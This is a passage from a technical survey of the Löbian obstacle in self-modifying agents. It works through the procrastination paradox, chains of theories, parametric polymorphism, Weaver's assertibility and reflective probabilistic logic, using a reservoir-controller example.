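The same argument applies on every later day, so the agent never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. The argument depends only on the agent's trust in its successor's reasoning, not on the details of the agent's design.

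A theory that includes its own soundness fails this test, but it is inconsistent. The guarded chain is more instructive because its theories are consistent. If the agent uses Tₙ on day n, each day's theory proves the next day's theory sound, so each day's agent finds the argument and waits. T₀ has then proved that the button will get pressed, but no agent ever presses it.

Consistency does not rule this out. A consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its theorems are true, but the model may contain extra "numbers" larger than any number reachable by counting up from 0. Logicians call such models nonstandard. In a model of T₀, the button is pressed on a day numbered by one of these extras, which never arrives in the real world.

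In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that applies to every chain of this kind. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Choosing a better guard therefore cannot make full trust workable. According to Fallenstein and Soares, almost the same paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities.

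An agent that uses a sound theory avoids the procrastination paradox because it waits only after proving that the button will get pressed, and whatever a sound theory proves is true. An agent on the finite ladder that starts with T₇ can put off pressing the button for seven days, but on the eighth it is using T₀, has no successor it can trust, and presses. With plain ZFC and no ladder, the agent presses on the first day. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that any fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

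### Trusting only some of the successor's theorems

An endless chain can be sound if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein's chain uses the same guard, but Tₙ has just one axiom beyond those of PA:

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁),

where Con(Tₙ₊₁) expresses that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect and Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ to PA plus the statement that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

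If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory does. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so if T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ would prove that as well and be inconsistent itself. T₁ is therefore consistent too, and the same argument applies to each later theory. This means every extra axiom is true, and the theories are sound.

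Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every *universal* theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. If a universal sentence is false, some number fails the check, and PA can prove that it fails. A theory containing PA that also proved the sentence would therefore be inconsistent. This is enough for the controller, because "the town never floods" is a universal sentence if a program can compute whether the town has flooded by a given time. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is to avoid destroying the world.

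"The button gets pressed eventually" is not a universal claim, because no single day could show it to be false. An agent using this chain cannot accept such a claim just because its successor asserts it, so it presses the button itself.

Each theory in the chain still proves slightly less than the one before, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. A successor with weaker axioms can nonetheless be more intelligent, because it can search faster or choose better what to prove. The decline is therefore compatible with the aim of the 2015 report on Vingean reflection, which MIRI presented as concerned with future versions far more intelligent than the current reasoner. Fallenstein also notes that the decline must stop after finitely many handovers if a theory's strength is measured in the standard way, by assigning it an ordinal, again because ordinals cannot descend forever.

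Logicians have since found a limit on endless chains of theories in which each trusts the next. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true universal sentence, and 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given check". Łełyk and Walsh report that Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh found an endless chain of 1-consistent theories, each proving the 1-consistency of the next, and showed that no program can list such a chain for 2-consistency.

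The argument, in outline, considers the sentence D: "some program lists an endless chain of theories, each proving the next 2-consistent, and the first is 2-consistent." Suppose D is true and call the first theory T₀. Each theory from T₁ onwards proves that its successor is 2-consistent, and this fact has the form "for every x there is a y". Because T₀ is 2-consistent, it is consistent with this fact. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together these imply D again, for the chain that begins at T₁, so T₀ plus D is consistent. A weak base theory contained in all the others can carry out this reasoning. The base theory plus D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

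Łełyk and Walsh show that endless chains of 2-consistent theories exist if no program has to be able to list them. How complex such a chain must be depends on how one encodes it. An agent could hardly use such a chain, because it has to write down its successor's axioms.

### Goals that add up over time

Most goals are not simply prohibitions, so Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that compares expected rewards. The agent has a default action f. Doing nothing is a reasonable default, since it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A component called the suggester, which is intelligent but not fully trusted, may propose another action a, with a proof that a does at least as well as f. The agent checks the proof and takes a if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes f.

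Let u(a, t) be the expected reward at step t after action a, between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be a weight that shrinks over time so that all the weights have a finite sum. The suggester has to prove that

Σ γₜ u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ u(f, t),

where both sums run over all future steps. This is not obviously a universal sentence. But it is equivalent to the following claim, for all numbers M and N:

(Σ up to M of γₜ u(a, t)) + (Σ after M of γₜ) ≥ Σ up to N of γₜ u(f, t).

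The left side adds up the proposed action's rewards through step M and assumes the maximum reward at every later step, while the right side adds up the default's rewards through step N and assumes zero reward after that. If the proposal is at least as good as the default, it passes every comparison. If it is worse, it fails once M and N are large enough. A program can check each comparison when the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable fractions. The claim that the proposal is at least as good is then universal, so an agent using Fallenstein's chain can rely on its successor's proofs of it.

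Discounting also changes the button problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the moment the button is pressed, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing now is worth 1, and waiting one step is worth 1/2. If pressing is the default, the proposal to wait fails once we count one step for waiting and two for pressing, because waiting is then worth at most 0 + 1/2 and pressing at least 1/2 + 1/4. The agent now cares when the button is pressed, which the original puzzle ruled out.

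Fallenstein and Soares could not extend this result to Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is better. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-based agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot approve a successor with the same theory, for the usual reason. It also has trouble proving that anything is *strictly better* than its default, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. With an inconsistent theory, the machine could approve any action, including the best one available, so its default might turn out to be optimal by luck.

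### One theory with a counter

In the chains so far, every successor gets a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents share one. It adds to a sound theory such as PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify. Call the result T_κ, and write φ[κ−1] for the sentence φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For every φ, T_κ has the axiom

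κ > 0 → (□_κ φ → φ[κ−1]).

If κ is positive and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ reduced by one. As before, φ may contain a variable.

Let Dry(t, j) mean that the town stays dry for j steps starting at time t. An agent acting at time t may take an action only if T_κ proves that the action leads to Dry(t, κ). Suppose the controller's proposed action at time t is to install a replacement that will act at t + 1 under the same rule.

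1. If κ = 0, then Dry(t, κ) covers no steps and is trivially true.
2. Suppose κ > 0. From the replacement's code, the controller proves that for every setting b, if the replacement chooses b, then T_κ proves "if the replacement chooses b, then Dry(t + 1, κ)".
3. By the axiom, for every b, if the replacement chooses b, then Dry(t + 1, κ − 1). The reduction affects only the number of steps, because κ appears nowhere else in the sentence.
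4. As before, it does no harm if the replacement finds no proof and leaves the gates alone.
5. The controller checks directly that the town stays dry during step t, while the installation takes place. One step plus κ − 1 steps makes κ steps, so Dry(t, κ) holds.

T_κ has now proved Dry(t, κ) in both cases, so the controller may install the replacement. The replacement can repeat the argument for its own successor, using the same theory and the same symbol κ. The number κ stands for goes down by one whenever an agent relies on its successor's proof, but the successor's code does not change.

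T_κ avoids Löb's theorem because it cannot prove κ > 0. It is also sound in a strong sense, since its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition fails. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of T_κ is also true when κ is n. So when κ is n + 1, each provable φ is true with κ reduced by one, as the new axioms require. By induction the axioms are true for every n.

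This theory also avoids the button problem. An agent using T_κ can trust tomorrow's proof only if κ is positive. To justify waiting, it would also have to cover the case κ = 0, where it can't trust that proof, so it presses the button.

The weakness is that κ corresponds to nothing in the agent's situation, such as the age of the reservoir or the number of replacements still to come, and it is hard to say what believing T_κ would mean. The guarantee is also weaker, because the controller wanted the town to stay dry forever and has proved only that it stays dry for κ steps. We can see from outside T_κ that the theorem holds for every κ, so the town does stay dry forever, but the controller cannot draw that conclusion in T_κ. The method also needs a goal that can be divided into steps, and "press the button at some time" cannot be.

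### Building the reflection principle in software

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tested how much of this would work in an existing proof assistant, a program like Lean. They used HOL4, which is based on higher-order logic (HOL), and implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out proving this principle in HOL alone, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a large cardinal exists.

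1. The large cardinal provides enough sets to construct, inside HOL, a model in which the rules of HOL hold.
2. A soundness theorem shows that everything HOL proves is true in this model. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, describe a computer-checked proof of this kind, which also covers HOL's rules for introducing definitions.
3. For a given φ, the software produces a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Since φ is true in the model, φ itself follows.

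The third part is necessary because, inside the model, a sentence about numbers or gate settings refers to sets that represent them, and these sets must be shown to behave like the originals. The software does this automatically for each sentence.

On the ladder, an agent that uses HOL with a large cardinal can trust a successor that uses plain HOL, which allows one handover. Fallenstein and Kumar went further by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implementing *model polymorphism*, which is related to the construction with κ. It also takes a number as its parameter, and the proof may construct a slightly different model of HOL for each value of that number.

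Fallenstein's reason for doing the work, given in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), was that researchers who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The implementation did run into difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's own polymorphism, which is a different thing with a similar name. HOL can leave a type open so that one theorem applies to lists of numbers, lists of gates or lists of anything else, and a translation into the model has to work for whatever type is later filled in. The software implements a way of reasoning and contains no agent that chooses actions. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to develop toy agents in HOL next, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

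## Can an agent approve a successor without proving its own soundness?

Ladders and endless chains get around Löb's theorem by changing the theories in which agents reason. An agent could instead keep one ordinary theory and change what it has to prove about its successor. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it posted a puzzle on the Alignment Forum for testing such rules, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X receives one of two questions:

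1. Would you like some chocolate?
2. Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if X, every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on, all answer yes to chocolate. Otherwise X is a loser. To keep logical uncertainty out of the puzzle, X can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence. For the reservoir controller, answering yes corresponds to keeping the town dry today, and accepting Y corresponds to installing a replacement.

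A program can easily win by answering yes and rejecting every successor, or by accepting only exact copies of its own source code. Neither program could ever improve itself, and the second would reject even a version of itself with one variable renamed.

A more natural program, Prover, answers yes and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. Prover is a winner because PA is sound, but it rejects itself.

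1. Suppose PA proves that Prover is a winner.
2. Winners accept only winners, so PA proves, for every Y, that if "Y is a winner" is provable, then Y is a winner.
3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. PA proves that Y is a loser, so by line 2 it also proves that "Y is a winner" has no proof.
4. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.

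### Getting no closer to losing

FairBot cooperates with its copy thanks to Löb's theorem, and cousin_it tried to use the same trick here. Let X accept Y when PA proves the sentence C, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, because C is trivial when Y is X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Unfortunately, it also accepts everything else:

1. Suppose □C. Then X accepts Y, because that is its rule.
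2. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too. This is C.
3. PA has proved □C → C, so by Löb's theorem it proves C, and X accepts Y.

The argument works for any Y, including programs that refuse chocolate, so X is a loser.

The version that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. (A step is a link in the chain, not a step of computation.) Let Comparer be a program X that answers yes and accepts Y when PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. We can show that Comparer is a winner:

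1. Comparer answers yes, so it can't lose in one step.
2. Suppose it can't lose within n steps. If it accepts Y, then PA has proved the comparison, and PA is sound, so Y can't lose within n steps.
3. This holds for every Y that Comparer accepts, so Comparer can't lose within n + 1 steps.
4. By induction, it never loses.

The Löbian collapse does not recur, because the second line of that argument is now weaker. If Comparer accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n steps, whereas the comparison needs the same n for both Comparer and Y.

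Comparer accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts Prover, although PA cannot prove that Prover is a winner. PA can prove that Comparer accepts everything Prover accepts, so any chain that made Prover lose would make Comparer lose just as soon.

Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y when PA proves both that Y answers yes and that Y accepts only programs that X accepts. Suppose Q answers yes and accepts only copies of itself. Then X accepts Q exactly when PA proves that X accepts Q. This makes "X accepts Q" a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it and X accepts Q.

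Comparer still acts only on proofs, but it no longer has to prove that the successor achieves the goal, only that the handover won't make failure come sooner. We use PA's soundness to conclude that Comparer wins, but Comparer never has to prove that PA is sound.

Amin's prototype applies a comparative test to a working system. A program may change its own interpreter if it supplies a proof, checked by Lean, that the change extends the old behaviour without altering it. The prototype accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The system again relies on the proof checker being sound, but doesn't have to prove that it is.

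### A solution that feels like cheating

*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes a harder game. In each round the agent has to answer a mathematical question and name a successor. The questions get harder, so the agent can't answer them all in advance.

The agent reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Before looking at its question, it searches for a program B such that the whole game provably goes well if every copy of the agent hands its work to B. It finds a B that answers the question using PA alone and names the original agent as successor. Each later copy also runs this search before looking at its question, so it finds the same B. The agent can therefore prove what all its successors will do.

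According to the post, this does look like a roundabout way of copying oneself, but the post identifies no principle that should forbid it. The post treats the Vingean principle as satisfied because the agent doesn't know the later answers. But the agent does foresee the choice of B, the one choice that matters for trust. A commenter suggested that the next version of the problem should require real self-improvement, though nobody in the discussion knew how to formalize that.

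### Proving that there will be a proof

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, goes back to Prover and changes the property it has to prove. He traces the idea to a suggestion made thirteen years earlier. Let T be the theory that the programs use. A program X is *good* if it answers yes to chocolate and every program it accepts is provably good:

good(X) ↔ X answers yes, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good(Y).

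The definition is circular, but "good" appears on the right only inside □, so the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. Let P be the program that answers yes and accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). P accepts itself:

1. P answers yes, so good(P) holds if, for every Y that P accepts, □good(Y).
2. P accepts Y only if □good(Y), because that is its rule.
3. The condition is therefore "if □good(Y), then □good(Y)", which T proves trivially.
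4. T has proved good(P), so P accepts P.

Prover had to infer that a statement was true from the fact that it was provable, but P needs only the fact that it is provable.

One commenter worried that many different properties might satisfy the circular definition, so P would trust its copies but not programs built on a different one. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all these properties provably equivalent. Payor also sketches a proof that P accepts Prover and everything Prover accepts.

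P rejects some programs that seem harmless. For example, suppose R accepts Y when □□good(Y), that is, when T proves that a proof of good(Y) exists. To accept R, T would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, T refutes good(Y), so the formula becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □(0 = 1), which a sound theory cannot do. R is in the same position as Weaver's machine when its assistant reports that a proof exists, and P can't approve of acting on such a report. Payor calls the approach brittle for reasons like this.

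To conclude that P is a winner, an outside observer has to assume that T is sound, so that each provably good program is in fact good. Consistency is not enough. For example, let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, but it proves □(0 = 1) and therefore □good(Y) for every Y. It therefore also proves that any program that answers yes is good, whatever successors that program accepts. P would then accept a program that hands over to one that refuses.

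The method also depends on the kind of goal. The chocolate goal, like keeping the town dry, requires every program in the chain to do its part. Suppose we apply the same method to the button from the procrastination paradox, and call a program good if it presses the button *or* hands over to a provably good program. Let D be a program that never presses the button and always hands over to its copy. Then good(D) is equivalent to □good(D), so it is another Henkin sentence. T proves it, so D passes even though the button is never pressed.

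Like Comparer, P drops the requirement to prove that its action achieves the goal. It proves only that each later handover will come with its own proof.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's proposal keeps provability as it is and adds a second predicate, W. Wφ means that φ is *assertible*: a perfect rational justification for φ exists, whether or not it is a proof in some particular formal system. In Weaver's 2013 axioms, a conjunction is assertible exactly when both its halves are, a disjunction exactly when at least one half is, and "for every n, φ(n)" exactly when every instance is. If φ → χ and φ are assertible, so is χ. The axioms also include *capture*, φ → Wφ, but not its converse, Wφ → φ, which Weaver calls *release*.

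The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume every sentence is either true or false. Weaver restores that assumption for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences containing W.

Start with a theory S that extends PA, and add W, these axioms and one more sentence stating that all the axioms so far are assertible. Call the result S⁺. It proves that everything provable in S⁺ is assertible:

□φ → Wφ, for every φ.

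The proof goes through an arbitrary S⁺ proof line by line. The extra sentence and capture show that the axioms are assertible, and each inference preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not apply because the conclusion is Wφ, not φ.

S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove that, for each number n, "n does not code a contradiction" is provable. Each instance is therefore assertible, and so is the statement about all n.

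Weaver then lets an agent act on Wφ whenever it may act on φ. This handles the cases his simpler rule couldn't. If the assistant reports that A is provable, the machine gets WA. "A or □A" gives "WA or WA", which is just WA. If every instance of A(n) is provable, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. The rule doesn't let the machine delete provability predicates. Deleting them would be disastrous, because it would turn PA's theorem "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1" into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

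Handing over to a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the agent has to approve all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second program think but not act. *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser 2014) gives another. Let G be the goal, and write W⁹G for G with nine W's in front. An agent that may act on W⁹G can build a successor that may act only on W⁸G. If the successor proves W⁸G, then W⁸G is provable and hence assertible, which gives the agent W⁹G. The agents all use the same theory, so they don't lose mathematical strength as the agents on the ladder do. But each successor has one fewer W, so the chain still ends.

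For an endless chain, Weaver replaces nine with a symbol κ₁ and adds the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary number allows an endless countdown, so κ₁ has to be nonstandard. Weaver suggests thinking of it as an unspecified, very large number. He was not satisfied with this approach, and told Muehlhauser that he preferred parametric polymorphism and suspected that the problem needed a better description.

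One can also object to acting on assertibility at all. S⁺ cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. By capture, ¬L is assertible. So if L were assertible, 0 = 1 would be too.
3. Suppose 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then neither is L. But that is what L states, so L holds, which contradicts line 1.

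In classical logic, it would now follow that 0 = 1 *is* assertible. This step is not valid in intuitionistic logic, so the system only refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proves the same result for a related system and takes it as a reason to leave out release.

An agent that acts on WA therefore cannot itself guarantee that W¬A is false. Weaver shows from outside the system that if S is sound, S⁺ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or such a sentence preceded by any number of W's. Consistency of S is not enough. If S is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, S⁺ proves W(0 = 1), and the agent may do anything that 0 = 1 would permit. Weaver's agent has to prove only that its goal is assertible, not that it is true.

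### Not always knowing what one believes

Löb's theorem depends on all three derivability conditions, so another option is to drop one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief. If Bφ means "the agent believes φ", the third condition becomes Bφ → BBφ, meaning that if the agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. Philosophers call this *positive introspection*.

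Standard logics of belief include this principle and also require that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent then believes that it does not believe 0 = 1, so it believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for belief, and it follows that the agent believes 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and keeps the other two conditions. An agent may then believe "if I believe p, then p is true" without believing p. In his counterexample to Löb's theorem, the agent is at a world w and considers only a world v possible. At v, p is false and the agent considers only v possible. So at v the agent doesn't believe p, which makes "if I believe p, then p is true" hold there. The agent at w therefore believes this conditional but does not believe p.

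Ahrenbach replaces introspection with a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In one version, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker version requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. He rejects the stronger rule that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because this would bring back positive introspection.

The agent can therefore believe that its beliefs are consistent, but it may believe something without believing that it believes it. This is awkward for a controller that has to reason about what its successor will believe. An agent whose beliefs are its theorems in PA also can't give up the third condition, because PA proves it. Ahrenbach offers his logics for agents that deal with the external world, as a complement to work on provability.

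His treatment of knowledge has a worse problem. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. An argument Weaver uses against release applies directly to them. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L. This is L itself, which is now a theorem, so the agent knows it, and we have a contradiction without using introspection.

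Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if Löb's theorem is not derivable in it, and his logics meet that definition. But he also insists that a realistic agent must be able to reason about self-referential sentences, and his logics become inconsistent once the language contains L. This argument doesn't apply to the belief operator alone, because beliefs needn't be true. The proposal gives up the premise that the agent's way of reaching conclusions satisfies all three derivability conditions.

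### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. In 1993 Dan Willard published the first of many articles on weaker theories that prove their own consistency. The main thing missing from the theories in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard 2020) is multiplication as a function that always gives a result. They treat it instead as a relation among three numbers. They can state that 6, 7 and 42 stand in this relation, but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that result, they can describe proofs but cannot carry out the self-referential construction behind Gödel's theorem.

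The exception is narrow. "Consistency" here refers to proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that breaks sentences into parts in search of contradictions. Willard (2011) reports in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that the result fails if we add the assumption that products always exist. Willard's 2020 paper shows that it also fails if the tableau method takes every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" as an axiom, even though the method can already derive each one.

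*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example that uses the ordinary notion of proof from axioms. The theory proves that each particular finite set built up from the empty set exists. Any finite number of its axioms also hold in some finite structure, so no finite part of the theory requires infinitely many objects. Pavel Pudlák's stronger form of Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, since that theorem covers consistent theories that can interpret a very weak arithmetic called Q.

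A controller using one of Willard's theories could not prove that the volume of water entering a reservoir, which is the inflow rate multiplied by time, exists for every rate and time. It would still lack the principle that whatever its successor proves is true, because consistency is weaker than soundness. In PA, a proof that the successor's theory is consistent at least shows that its universal theorems are true, but that step requires PA's ability to reason about arbitrary computations. Willard's theories drop the premise that the agent's theory contains ordinary arithmetic, and so lose much of what the controller needs to reason about programs.

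## Does the obstacle disappear when beliefs are probabilities?

The reservoir controller has so far acted only on proofs. Suppose it instead assigns a probability to every sentence and installs a replacement if the town is likely enough to stay dry. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for this kind of reasoning, which removes an obstacle. But as Demski and colleagues point out, he did not show that any agent would trust its successor.

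We can see where Löb's proof breaks by replacing "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 80%". We suppose the controller's system proves "if φ has a probability of at least 80%, then φ". We again construct a self-referential sentence ψ, this time equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 90%, then φ". The system can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose ψ has a probability of at least 91%.
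2. Then the system is at least 99% sure that ψ has a probability of at least 90%.
3. ψ and the claim in line 2 together imply φ. The doubts about them add up to at most 10%, so φ has a probability of at least 90%, which is more than 80%.
4. By assumption, φ.

The system has now proved "if ψ has a probability of at least 91%, then φ". To derive ψ and finish as Löb did, it would need the same conditional with 90% in place of 91%. The two thresholds differ because of line 2, which replaces the derivability condition □φ → □□φ. A system that knows its own probabilities only approximately can be sure that a probability of 91% is above 90%, or above 90.999%, but not that it is at least 91%. The difference between the thresholds can therefore be made as small as we like, but not zero.

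Löb's theorem itself is also false when "is provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 80%". Let φ be 0 = 1. If the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 80%. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 80%, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. The theorem would then imply that the system proves 0 = 1, but a consistent system doesn't. The same argument fails for provability in PA, because PA can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

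*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explains that the argument for FairBot cooperating with its copy depends on Löb's theorem, so without the theorem it does not carry over directly to agents that act on probabilities. The post considers whether Payor's lemma, which gives a similar result without Löb's theorem, could be used instead.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Using probabilities helps only if some assignment of them can refer to itself without contradiction. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that truth cannot do this. No consistent theory able to describe its own sentences has a predicate True for which it proves True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a liar sentence L, equivalent to ¬True(L), and the theory would prove the contradiction True(L) ↔ ¬True(L).

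The usual response is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language, which leads to a ladder of languages much like the ladder of theories. Some logicians instead let sentences such as L be neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász objected that many properties that matter for self-reference then have no truth value either, and that the language has no predicate for picking out the sentences that lack one (quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, 2013). They proposed giving sentences probabilities instead.

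These probabilities have to respect the logic of some base theory, such as ZFC. An assignment P is *coherent* if there is a way of drawing a model of the base theory at random such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in the model drawn. Every theorem of the base theory then has probability 1, and every sentence it refutes has probability 0.

The language also needs its own expression for these probabilities, which we can write Prob(φ). Christiano and his co-authors require P to be nearly right about Prob. Their *reflection principle* states that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

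if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

If the controller gives the dam a 72% chance of holding, the principle makes it certain that the probability it assigned is between 71% and 73%, and also between 71.99% and 72.01%, but does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 72%.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that P cannot also satisfy the converse, that whatever P is certain of about Prob is true of P. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Prob(G) < 1".

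1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, P is certain that Prob(G) < 1. This is G itself, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. So P(G) = 1.
2. P is therefore certain of G, which means it is certain that Prob(G) < 1.
3. With the converse, it would follow that P(G) < 1, which contradicts line 1.

Without the converse, the argument stops at line 2. P is then certain of something false about itself, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

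The principle handles the liar paradox in the same way. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "Prob(K) < 1/2". If P(K) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to "Prob(K) > 1/2", which implies that K is false, so P(K) would be 0. If P(K) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to "Prob(K) < 1/2", which is equivalent to K, so P(K) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(K) is exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to Prob(K) lying in any interval around 1/2, however narrow, and probability 1/2 to its lying below 1/2.

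To prove that such a P exists, Christiano and his co-authors start with an arbitrary coherent assignment (the *proposal*) and list every interval statement that is true of it. A *response* to the proposal is any coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every statement on the list. They need to show that some P is a response to itself.

For K alone, we can graph the response's probability against the proposal's. Every response gives K probability 1 if the proposal gives it less than 1/2, and probability 0 if the proposal gives it more than 1/2. If the proposal gives it exactly 1/2, the interval statements don't constrain the response, which may give K any probability from 0 to 1. The graph is a step whose vertical side crosses the diagonal, where response equals proposal, at 1/2.

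Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences at once, provided that any mixture of two responses is also a response and that the graph includes its boundary. The reflection principle meets the second condition because it uses open intervals. A number strictly between a and b stays there if it changes only slightly, whereas an exact statement such as Prob(φ) = a would become false after the smallest change in Prob(φ).

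*How to express self-referential probability* offers a rival treatment adapted from Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which a troublesome sentence may have only a range of probabilities, such as "at least 0 and at most 1", rather than a single value. Christiano's approach keeps the single values but gives up exact knowledge of them.

### Certain of each case but not of the rule

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a discussion post about the result, said that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

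No program can compute a coherent assignment P, and any program that estimates P for every sentence must be off by at least 1/2 on some sentence. Given such a program, let q be a program that uses it to estimate the probability of "q outputs 0", and then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Since q halts, the base theory proves what it outputs. If q outputs 0, then "q outputs 0" has probability 1, but the estimate was at most 1/2. If q outputs 1, the sentence has probability 0, but the estimate was above 1/2. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that any computable distribution gives the logically consistent outcomes a total probability of zero.

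Even an agent that somehow had P could not fully trust it. Suppose P were certain that Prob is coherent and obeys the reflection principle for every sentence. By line 1 of the argument about G, P would then also be certain that Prob(G) = 1. This is the negation of G, so P(G) would be 0, but we have just shown from outside that P(G) = 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the principle for every sentence.

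Suppose the replacement has the same beliefs P as the controller. For any one sentence, the controller can be certain, to any desired accuracy, what probability the replacement gives it. But the controller rejects the general statement that covers all sentences, and it would need a statement of that kind to approve a program without checking its conclusions one by one.

Another problem is that, according to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every model in the lottery is nonstandard. P is certain that Prob(G) is below 1 and, for each ordinary number n, certain that it is above 1 − 1/n. In a model drawn from the lottery, the difference between Prob(G) and 1 is therefore positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n, which requires numbers beyond the ordinary ones. The endless chains of theories that each prove the next one sound have the same defect,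 and the procrastination paradox affects both them and P.

### An oracle that may toss coins

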